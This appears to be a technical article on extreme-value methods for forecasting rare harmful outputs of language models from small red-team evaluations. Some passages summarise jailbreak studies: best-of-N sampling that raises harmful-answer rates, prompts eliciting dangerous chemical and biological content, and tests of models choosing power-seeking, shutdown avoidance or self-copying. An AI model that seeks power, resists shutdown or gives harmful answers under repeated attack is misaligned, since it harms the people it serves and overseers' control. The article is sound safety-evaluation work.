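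The standard error of Hill's estimate is $\xi/\sqrt{k}$, according to the variance formula in *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*. Here that is $0.5/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.022$, which looks small. But $\xi$ sits in an exponent. *Second-order refined peaks-over-threshold modelling for heavy-tailed distributions* (2009) gives a large-sample variance for the estimated rate, which in the notation used here becomes

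$$\text{SE}(\log \hat p) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+L^2}{k}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{1-\tau}{p}$$

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the threshold, and the $L^2$ comes from uncertainty about $\xi$. In the example, $L = \log 2{,}500 \approx 7.8$, so uncertainty about $\xi$ accounts for more than 98% of the variance. The standard error of $\log \hat p$ is 0.35, so one standard error multiplies or divides the rate by about 1.4, and a 95% interval runs from 1 to 4 in 100,000.

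With only the 96 exceedances that Wang and colleagues' rule allows, the standard error of $\xi$ rises to 0.051 and the interval widens to between 6 and 70 in a million. Errors in $\xi$ can also come from a tail that is not quite a power law, which standard errors don't account for. With the 95th percentile held at 2, the estimated failure rate is about 3 in a million if $\xi$ is 0.4 and about 26 times as high, or 70 in a million, if $\xi$ is 0.6.

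The table repeats the calculation for other critical levels, keeping the 500 exceedances. The last column shows roughly how many graded outputs it would take to get the same relative precision by counting failures.

| Critical level | Estimated rate | One standard error multiplies the rate by | Outputs needed by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 400,000 |
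| 1,000 | 2 in 10 million | 1.7 | 16 million |
| 10,000 | 2 in a billion | 2.1 | 860 million |

At a critical level of 100, the method gets from 10,000 outputs the precision that would otherwise take 400,000, which is why it is attractive. The last row is more worrying. 10,000 outputs can determine a rate of 2 in a billion to within a factor of about two only if the power law continues exactly for another seven orders of magnitude in probability. The standard error grows only with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance because its calculation assumes that the power law holds.

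*The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) also gives a formal limit on the extrapolation distance. The extrapolated quantile is consistent only if the absolute value of the logarithm of the expected number of observations above it becomes small relative to $\sqrt{k}$. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) concludes that, in practice, a more extreme target needs more exceedances. At 500 exceedances, the formal limit is too weak to stop a developer from reporting the last row.

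### The position of zero matters

The power-law formula uses ratios of scores, so it needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Response length has one, but a grader's severity scale may not, since the choice to start it at 0 or 1 is largely arbitrary.

Suppose the developer in the example adds one point to every score and to the critical level. The outputs and the true failure rate stay the same. The threshold becomes 3 and the critical level becomes 101. The average log ratio above the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.38, so the estimated rate falls from 20 in a million to about 5 in a million. The effect is large here because the threshold is only 3. In theory it disappears as the threshold rises, because one point matters less next to a large score.

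The generalized Pareto distribution avoids this by modelling how far a score lies above the threshold, which doesn't change when the whole scale shifts. With threshold $u = Q(\tau)$ and scale $\sigma$, the rate is

$$\hat p = (1-\tau)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{c-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes regression versions in which $u$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ all depend on the features. The formula also covers exponential-like and bounded tails, which Hill's estimator cannot, because its estimate of $\xi$ is always positive. However, the estimates are noisier. By the formulas in *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, the standard error of $\xi$ becomes $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.067 in the example, three times Hill's. When the rate's standard error includes the uncertainty in both $\sigma$ and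 $\xi$, one standard error multiplies the rate by about 2.0, and the 95% interval runs from 5 in a million to 8 in 100,000. For severity scores with an arbitrary zero, this wider interval better reflects the uncertainty.

### Averaging over prompts

With prompt features in the model, each prompt has its own curve and its own failure rate. Composite regression gives each feature the same effect at every quantile level, and this constant effect conflicts with the power law. Suppose role play adds one point at every level, so that the 95th percentile is 2 for ordinary prompts and 3 for role play. Extrapolating to the 2-in-100,000 level multiplies both by 50, giving 100 and 150. The effect of role play is then 50 points, although the fitted model holds it at one point for every level.

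Fitting the model to log scores removes the conflict. The 95th percentile of the log score is the log of the 95th percentile, so nothing is lost in going back and forth, and a common slope now means that role play multiplies scores by the same factor at every level. (Scores of zero can take any small positive value, since moving a score that stays below every fitted surface does not change the fit.) Under a power law the intercepts then satisfy

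$$b_{\tau^*} = b_\tau + \xi \log\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau^*}$$

In this model, the intercepts lie on a straight line with slope $\xi$ when plotted against $-\log(1-\tau)$, so a developer can check whether the fitted intercepts look straight before extending the line. A feature that multiplies scores by $m$ multiplies the failure rate by $m^{1/\xi}$. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) studies models of this type, in which features scale the tail probability but do not change its index, and Reynkens provides software for them.

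The population rate is the average of the prompts' own rates. For $m$ prompts with features $x_1, \dots, x_m$, drawn from the distribution of interest,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (1-\tau)\left(\frac{\hat Q(\tau \mid x_j)}{c}\right)^{1/\hat\xi}$$

If $\hat Q(\tau \mid x_j)$ is already above $c$ for some prompts, their rate exceeds $1-\tau$ and should be estimated from the lower fitted levels instead. The $m$ prompts need not be the ones the developer tested, because the formula uses only their features. They could be a large, ungraded sample of real traffic, provided that features predict severity there as they do in the test.

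It is important to average the rates and not the features. Suppose 5% of prompts involve role play, with a 95th percentile of 10, and the rest have a 95th percentile of 2. With $\xi = 0.5$ and $c = 100$, the rates are 50 in 100,000 for role play and 2 in 100,000 for the rest. The population rate is

$$0.05 \times \frac{50}{100{,}000} + 0.95 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000} = \frac{4.4}{100{,}000}$$

and role play accounts for more than half of it. Putting the average feature values into the log-score model gives 2.3 in 100,000, roughly half the right answer. The mix matters too. If role play made up 20% of deployment prompts, the rate would be about 12 in 100,000 with no change in the model's behaviour.

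All this assumes that every kind of prompt has the same tail index. If role-play prompts had a heavier tail as well as higher scores, they would account for a growing share of failures as the critical level rose, and an estimate with a pooled $\xi$ would not reflect that. Wang's software package *Extreme Regression of Quantiles* includes a test of whether the index is constant across features. With few exceedances per group, though, passing the test is weak evidence that it is.

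### Quantile index regression

The power-law route fits some quantiles first and worries about the shape of the tail afterwards. Zhang and colleagues reverse the order. They assume a formula for the quantile function on a whole interval from some level $\tau_0$ up to 1, and its parameters, which they call indices, depend on the features. The formulas they consider have the form

$$Q(\tau) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\, S(\tau, \theta_3)$$

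with a location $\theta_1$, a positive scale $\theta_2$ and a tail parameter $\theta_3$. Two choices of $S$ matter most here:

$$S_{\text{Tukey lambda}} = \frac{\tau^{\theta_3} - (1-\tau)^{\theta_3}}{\theta_3}, \qquad S_{\text{generalized Pareto}} = \frac{1 - (1-\tau)^{\theta_3}}{\theta_3}$$

The tail parameter is the negative of the tail index, $\theta_3 = -\xi$, so a fitted value of −0.5 means a heavy tail with $\xi = 0.5$. When $\tau$ is near 1, $\tau^{\theta_3}$ is also close to 1 and the two curves behave alike. They differ at lower values of $\tau$, and the Tukey lambda form can approximate many familiar distributions, including the normal and the Cauchy.

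Each index is a function of its own linear combination of features. Role play can therefore raise all scores, spread them out or make the tail heavier, whereas the simple composite model allowed only the first. The parameters minimise the composite loss

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_{\tau_k}\!\left(y_i - Q(\tau_k, \theta(x_i))\right)$$

This loss replaces the free intercepts in the earlier composite loss with a formula that links the quantile levels through three indices. When the levels all lie on one side of the median and $\theta_3 < 1$, the Tukey lambda form needs at least three levels, as does the generalized Pareto form. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the number of levels makes little difference beyond that minimum, and they suggest using five or ten, equally spaced. The fitted quantiles never cross because the formula always increases with $\tau$, but the loss is no longer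 convex, so Zhang and colleagues minimise it by gradient descent.

The level at which a prompt's curve reaches $c$ gives the prompt's failure rate. The generalized Pareto form can be solved for this level directly, while the Tukey lambda form needs a numerical search. Averaging over prompts then works as before.

The analyst must still choose which quantile levels to fit. The highest should be as close to the target as the data allow. The lowest is harder to choose, because starting lower uses more data but requires the formula to hold over more of the distribution. In simulations with 2,000 observations, starting at the median instead of the 90th percentile cut the mean squared error at the 99.5th percentile from 1.30 to 0.57 for one set of feature values. The simulated data followed the Tukey lambda form exactly, so starting low had no downside. When Zhang and colleagues used the wrong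 function to link the tail parameter to the features, performance got much worse.

For real data, they choose the bottom of the range by prediction error, which compares the share of held-out observations below the predicted quantile with the share that should fall below it. They apply the method to the heights of 6,858 children in India to study malnutrition. The outcome is −100 times the log of height, which puts the shortest children in the upper tail, and there are 328 features, including interactions. With the top of the range fixed at 0.99, they chose 0.96 as the bottom by cross-validation. They then predicted the 99.1st and 99.5th percentiles and repeated the exercise on 100 random splits of the data. At both percentiles, quantile index regression had lower prediction errors than penalised quantile regression and an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' extrapolation.

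This is encouraging, but the targets are not very extreme. In the full sample, about 62 children lie above the 99.1st percentile and 34 above the 99.5th, so even the higher target is on the safe side of Chernozhukov and colleagues' working boundary of 30 observations. We can check predictions at these levels because some children lie above them. But with 10,000 outputs and a target level of 0.99998, every curve that passes above the highest score gets the same prediction error, whether it puts the target quantile at 100 or at 10,000.

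### What the standard error leaves out

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of a predicted quantile shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ at any level in the assumed interval, even an extreme level with no data near it. The proof works because the fitted levels stay fixed as the sample grows. With levels from 0.96 to 0.99, a constant share of the data informs the three indices, so their errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The extreme quantile is a smooth function of those indices, so its error shrinks at the same rate. Four times as much data will halve the error, but the error can still be large because a small change in $\theta_3$ moves a distant quantile a long way.

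Every step after the first depends on the formula being exactly right from $\tau_0$ to 1. If it's wrong, the estimated indices converge to the values that fit best at the chosen levels, and the standard error measures their distance from those values rather than from the truth.

For example, suppose we fit the generalized Pareto form to normally distributed scores at the levels 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. Three indices can match three quantiles perfectly, so with enough data there is no visible misfit. The fitted $\xi$ is about −0.15, which implies a maximum score 4.77 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated failure rate is therefore exactly zero for any critical level above that maximum. But normally distributed scores exceed it about once in a million outputs, or 50 times in a deployment of 50 million. Collecting more data at the same three levels shrinks the standard error but doesn't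 correct the estimated maximum.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecified fit has no guarantee outside the fitted levels, and advise placing those levels near the target. A developer with 10,000 outputs can do that for the 99.5th percentile, but not for a rate of 2 in 100,000, which has no usable levels nearby.

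## How accurate have tail forecasts for language models been?

One way to test an extrapolation is to collect a large sample, forecast its worst scores from a small part of it, and compare the forecast with the actual scores. Nobody appears to have tested quantile index regression this way on language-model outputs. The closest test so far is from February 2025, when Jones and colleagues tested a simpler method that fits a straight line through the ten highest scores.

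### A score for prompts that have not failed

Their score belongs to a prompt, not to a single output. It starts from the elicitation probability $p$ and takes logarithms twice:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

This score spreads out probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in a billion tries scores −3.0, one that produces it 1% of the time scores −1.5, 50% scores 0.37 and 99% scores 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line upwards never gives a probability above 1.

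Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have an exponential-like tail, with $\xi = 0$, known as the Gumbel case. They chose this shape partly by analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows, and they call the result the Gumbel-tail method. They estimate $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares on the ten highest evaluation scores.

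The forecast for a deployment of $n$ prompts is $Q(n)$, the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The formula printed in the paper has $\log n - b$ instead, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the version with the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

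Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through a score of −2.5 at the 1-in-100 level and −1.5 at the 1-in-1,000 level. Then $a = -2.303$ and $b = -10.36$, and the line continues like this:

| Prompts $n$ | Score $Q(n)$ | $-\log p$ | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 12.2 | 5 in a million |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 19% |
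| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 55% |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p$ by 2.72, following the power law that Jones and colleagues report. The formula with the sign as printed would have given 99.99% for the last forecast, so the reported results presumably come from the correct formula.

The line can also be used in the other direction, to go from a score to a share of prompts. A prompt that fails 50% of the time scores 0.37, and at that score the line gives a share of about one prompt in 74,000. This is the same step as going from a critical level to a failure rate, except that it counts prompts that fail routinely instead of individual outputs.

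### From 1,000 prompts to 90,000

In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that a model would answer each prompt with one particular harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

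The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, so it extrapolates from ordinary prompts as well as bad ones. Jones and colleagues call this method log-normal, because a normal distribution of scores makes $-\log p$ log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten and 2 means a factor of a hundred.

| Quantity forecast | Line through ten scores | Normal fit to all scores |
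|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt's probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, for a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst prompt's probability of a harmful answer, by repeated sampling | 0.17 | no fit |
| Worst prompt's probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of prompts above 50%, for a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

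An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average, so the method was usually decent but sometimes very inaccurate. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. For a safety evaluation, it is better to overestimate the rate of harmful outputs than to underestimate it.

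Increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's average error from a factor of about 100 to about 22, but barely changed the normal fit's error. We should expect this if the normal fit has the wrong shape, because more data would only make the estimate of the wrong curve more precise. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

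The second row of the table is closest in form to the problem of a critical level. The score was the probability of a revealing keyword once the model had written the words before it. The thresholds ran from 10% to 90%, and a forecast counted only if fewer than one prompt in $m$ truly exceeded the threshold, where $m$ is the size of the evaluation set. The line's forecasts were off by a factor of about six and the normal fit's by a factor of about 4,500. Averaging the line's forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved its error on the log scale, but a developer normally has only one evaluation set.

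The quantity in the third row is the most closely related to the failure rate. When the chance of at least one failure is small, it is roughly $n$ times the rate per output, so an error of 1.3 means the estimated failure rate is off by a factor of about 20. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts by resampling their 100,000 prompts, which slightly understates the true risk for the largest deployments.

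The repeated-sampling test accounts for the many different sentences in which a model can give away the same information. For each of 10,000 prompts per substance, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the keyword. They then forecast the keyword's probability on the worst prompt among 1,000 to 10,000, with an average absolute error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5 (the main text reports 0.172 and the appendix 0.12). Using the highest probability seen in the evaluation as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases.

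The error of 0.17 is not really comparable with the 1.7 in the first row. With 100 answers per prompt, the smallest nonzero probability the test can record is 1%, so a forecast can be off by at most two powers of ten.

The misaligned-action test used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, instead of hostile prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts look very accurate partly because many of the evaluation sets already contained a prompt that made the misaligned choice more likely than not. Without those sets, the line's error rises from 0.06 to 0.19 and the normal fit's from 0.12 to 0.28. When Jones and colleagues averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

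### Tests by other groups

All of these models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on a current frontier model. Schwarzer and Niekum ran the main later test, on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

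With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true worst-case probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts did not consistently improve or worsen with model size. The factor was 55 for the smallest Gemma model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest. This was a hard test, since 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest evaluation set that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors are for the worst deployment sizes. But the result is hard to dismiss because the prompts came from real users.

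Schwarzer and Niekum also attribute part of the error to noise that would be there even if the tail were perfectly straight, and that pushes the forecast upwards on average. The method treats the highest of $m$ scores as a 1-in-$(m+1)$ event, though it is typically rarer than that. It also regresses log share on score and then inverts the line, which gives higher forecasts beyond the data than regressing score on log share would. For a hundredfold extrapolation from ten scores, the average forecast is right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the intended one. This bias is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low, and with their remark about another experiment that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

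The rest of the error depends on the model and the prompts. The line overestimates the rate of harmful outputs if the tail is lighter than exponential, and underestimates it if the tail is heavier or if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the evaluation missed.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) objected to using a fixed harmful sentence. They instead estimated each prompt's probability of producing any harmful answer, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the samples. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests to evaluation and 70% to deployment, then forecast the chance that the worst deployment prompt's probability would exceed various thresholds. The forecasts closely matched the observed results. But the test was easy because the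 deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

### Many attempts at the same request

The tests so far increase the number of prompts, but a determined user can also repeat one request until the model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

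Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this kind of growth from a small number of attempts. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For each request they count the successes in $n$ attempts, and they choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make all the counts most likely. Under this model, the share of requests that still hold out after $N$ attempts shrinks like $N^{-\alpha}$. If $A_n$ is the share that succeeded within $n$ attempts, the forecast is

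$$\hat A_N = 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

For example, if 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.3, the share that have not succeeded is forecast to fall from 30% to 15% by 1,000 attempts, which gives a forecast success rate of 85%.

The simpler alternative uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It therefore gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding, which makes the forecast too low. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict success within 1,000 attempts, on 159 requests and with twelve combinations of attack method, model and grader. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve listed errors average 1.66.) Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, the worst by six points.

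This is impressive, but the true success rates ranged from 72% to 100%, so none of these failures was rare. The forecast also depends on the bottom of the distribution, while the line depends on the top, which is the end Jones and colleagues needed. After many attempts, the requests that still haven't succeeded are those with the lowest chances of success, and $\alpha$ describes how many of them there are.

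### The straight line is a quantile function

Write the line in terms of the quantile level $\tau$ by putting $S = 1-\tau$ and solving for the score:

$$Q(\tau) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\,\bigl[-\log(1-\tau)\bigr], \qquad \theta_1 = -\frac{b}{a}, \quad \theta_2 = -\frac{1}{a}$$

This is a two-parameter quantile function, namely the generalized Pareto form with $\xi$ fixed at zero. In the example above, $\theta_1 = -4.5$ and $\theta_2 = 0.434$. A composite check loss can fit it too:

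$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2} \; \sum_{k=1}^K w_k \sum_{i=1}^m \rho_{\tau_k}\!\bigl(\psi_i - \theta_1 - \theta_2 s_k\bigr), \qquad s_k = -\log(1-\tau_k)$$

Both parameters enter linearly, so with non-negative weights the fit is still a linear-programming problem, unlike the general form of quantile index regression. The published method therefore needs only a small change to become composite quantile regression. The claims below about the benefits of that change are inferences, because no study appears to have compared the two fits on language-model data.

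The first change would be to the weights. Least squares gives the ten highest scores equal weight, although with a straight tail the sampling variance of the highest score is about 16 times that of the tenth. The composite loss can give less weight to the least reliable levels. With only ten scores, however, reweighting can't help much. For forecasts of the worst of 891 scores from the top ten of 44, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that on a straight tail no reasonable method could reduce noise enough to cut the mean squared error by more than about half.

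Using more scores makes a larger difference. For an efficient fit to the top $k$ of $m$ scores, the standard error of the forecast at $n$ prompts is about $\theta_2\sqrt{(1+L^2)/k}$, with $L = \log(kn/m)$. In the example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts was 55%. The top ten scores give a one-standard-error range of 21% to 79%, and the top 100 narrow it to 40% to 67%. But using the top 100 requires the line to be straight from the 90th percentile up, not just from the 99th. The normal fit's poor record shows how inaccurate a forecast can be when it relies on ordinary prompts and the wrong formula.

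The second change would be to add prompt features. Replacing $\theta_1$ with $x^\top\beta$ lets the line's height vary between prompts while keeping a common slope $\theta_2$. With 19 substances, for instance, each could have its own height, while data from all of them could be used to estimate the slope, which has the most effect on a long extrapolation. Jones and colleagues fitted each case separately, but their data could probably be used to test whether the slopes are similar enough to share.

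The composite fit has a large-sample standard error. Jones and colleagues gave no error bars and listed them as future work. The usual formula would account for sampling noise but not for error from a curved tail. It would also treat each elicitation probability as exact, which is reasonable when the analyst computes it directly but not when it is estimated from 100 sampled answers. Letting $\xi$ vary would help check for curvature but make the forecast noisier.

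### How far a backtest reaches

A backtest could settle whether any of these changes helps. An evaluator would fit both methods to the same small random part of a large set of scores, forecast the rest, and repeat with new splits. Many splits are needed because the worst withheld score depends partly on luck. Even with a perfect forecast and a straight tail, that score's rarity typically differs from the expected value by a factor of three or four. The main test by Jones and colleagues has few splits for large deployments, since its 100,000 prompts provide nine separate splits for a deployment of 10,000 but only one for a deployment of 90,000. They partly make up for this by covering many substances and several models.

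A random split also ensures that the evaluation and deployment prompts have the same distribution. In real deployments the distributions may differ, so the check by Williams and colleagues is valuable even though it counts failures and does not extrapolate a tail. The researchers replay conversations with a candidate model, then repeat the measurement on real traffic after its release, as OpenAI explains. They tested four models on about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed the predictions before seeing any usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

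Neither kind of backtest can check a rate much lower than one divided by its sample size. Suppose a method forecasts a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, and the evaluator has withheld 100,000 outputs. If the forecast is right, the sample should contain about two failures, and the chance of finding none is 14%. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance of finding none is 82%, so finding none favours the lower rate by about six to one. If the true rate is ten times higher, the sample should contain about 20 failures, which would clearly show that the forecast was too low.

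Now suppose the forecast is 1 in 10 million. The same 100,000 outputs would contain no failures 99% of the time if the forecast were right, 90% of the time if the true rate were ten times higher, and 99.99% of the time if it were a hundred times lower, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

Forecasting at larger scales means assuming that a method that works from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 will also work from 100,000 to 10 million. Jones and colleagues expect their line to extend to billions of prompts, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Schwarzer and Niekum's data give some reason to doubt this. They used the offensive-word score on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and always forecast a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, about right with 5,000 and too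 high with 25,000, so a developer who had backtested only at 5,000 would have thought the method nearly unbiased.

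## Do red-team scores have heavy tails?

Power-law extrapolation only makes sense if scores have a heavy tail, and the example that produced a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 assumed one. In that example, the 95th percentile was 2, the 99th was 4.47 and the critical level was 100. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normally distributed, can match the same two percentiles. Its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the log scale have to satisfy

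$$\mu + 1.645\,\sigma = \log 2, \qquad \mu + 2.326\,\sigma = \log 4.47$$

which gives $\sigma = 1.18$ and $\mu = -1.25$. A score of 100 is then 4.96 standard deviations above the mean, and the failure rate is about 4 in 10 million. In 50 million outputs, the power law predicts 1,000 severe failures and the log-normal about 18.

With 10,000 outputs, the two curves are hard to tell apart at the 99.9th percentile. The power law gives a score of 14.1 there and the log-normal gives 11.0, but only about ten outputs score higher, so the standard error of the estimated percentile is between 11% and 16%. A developer can compare the curves more precisely by taking all 500 scores above the 95th percentile, dividing each by the score at that percentile, and taking logarithms. Under a power law, the standard deviation of these logs equals their mean, while under this log-normal it is 0.89 times the mean.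 The standard error of that ratio is about 0.045, so a test would detect the difference more often than not. Rejecting the power law would still not show which curve to use instead.

The log-normal has a tail index of zero, but over any limited range it behaves like a power law with a slowly falling index. Here the index is 0.57 at the 95th percentile, 0.44 at the 99th and 0.26 at the 99.999th.

### Toxicity scores

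The closest published measurement is of toxicity. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had four open-weight models complete 30,000 text openings each and scored the completions with Detoxify, a classifier that outputs the probability that a text is toxic. The openings come from a standard benchmark and are milder than typical red-team attacks.

| Model | ξ on the probability scale, above the 95th percentile | ξ on the logit scale, above the 99th percentile |
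|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.210 | −0.179 |

These scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1, so they can't have the extremely heavy tails that the middle column implies. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalized Pareto form for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo to the 99th percentile, the estimate fell from 1.21 to −1.01.

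The last column uses the logit, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. On this scale the fit passes for all four models, and the tails are light.

Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed readings to the ceiling at 1. The ceiling does explain the −1.01, since many of Mistral-Nemo's worst scores are bunched just below it. But the positive values probably have a simpler cause. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail, so that the share above $t$ is proportional to $e^{-t/b}$. Far below the ceiling, $s$ is close to $e^{\text{logit}}$, and near the ceiling, $1-s$ is close to $e^{-\text{logit}}$. Therefore

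$$P(S > s) \propto s^{-1/b} \ \text{ for small } s, \qquad P(S > s) \propto (1-s)^{1/b} \ \text{ for } s \text{ near } 1$$

At low thresholds the tail is a power law with $\xi = b$, and at high thresholds it is bounded with $\xi = -b$. If $b$ is about 1, a single light-tailed distribution of logits therefore gives estimates near 1 at low thresholds and near −1 at high ones. Mistral-Nemo's estimates roughly followed this pattern. Most scores in this data set are tiny (Qwen's average was about 0.003 in a pilot run), so the 95th percentile is far below the maximum score.

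The logit estimates are fairly rough because the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300 exceedances, and their 95% intervals extend about 0.1 on either side. For the two larger models, the whole interval is below zero, which would mean that even the logits have an upper limit.

### Five gates and a sample size

The main aim of Zhou's study was to find out whether the tail index can distinguish two models that look alike on simpler measures. Before comparing two estimates of $\xi$, the protocol requires the models to pass five gates:

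1. Their mean scores are nearly the same.
2. Their average scores among the worst tenth of outputs are nearly the same.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. Each model's exceedances pass a goodness-of-fit test for the generalized Pareto form.
5. Each estimate of $\xi$ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by 0.02 in quantile level.

A difference then counts only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap and the estimates are more than 0.10 apart.

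The sample-size formula follows from the standard error of each estimate, $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ exceedances. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two models, each needs

$$k \ge \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, $2(1.96+0.84)^2 \approx 15.7$. With $\xi$ near zero and $\Delta = 0.10$, the required sample is about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Zhou describes this as a minimum. In simulations, the full rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, and its detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 0.15.

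Differences of this size greatly affect estimated failure rates. In the power-law example, raising $\xi$ from 0.5 to 0.6 more than tripled the estimated rate. Detecting that change in $\xi$ would take about 3,500 exceedances per model.

The pilot run had too few exceedances to estimate $\xi$ reliably. Zhou gave Qwen 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to the model's internal representation of the input. With 100 exceedances in each condition, $\xi$ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. By the formula above, that gap of 0.28 was only about one standard error, so it was weak evidence that noise changes $\xi$. With 30,000 prompts, the gap was 0.009.

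A second apparent finding depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds. Only one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, passed the first four gates and both final criteria, and only at the 97th percentile, where the difference was 0.139. The result was unstable, so it failed the fifth gate, and Zhou calls it a false positive.

Rerunning that pair with more prompts would settle whether the difference is real. Until then, "inconclusive" is a better label, because the fifth gate is very strict at this sample size. Moving from the 97th to the 99th percentile cuts the exceedances from 900 to 300. Even if both tails were exactly generalized Pareto, sampling noise alone would make at least one of the two models fail the gate about half the time. The pair still differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, but the intervals overlapped.

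The study also used a second scorer, which measures how improbable each completion is under another language model. This score has no ceiling, but the generalized Pareto form failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds. Stray code, website boilerplate and leftover formatting scored highest, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text. A severe failure with a separate cause would make the tail hard to fit for the same reason.

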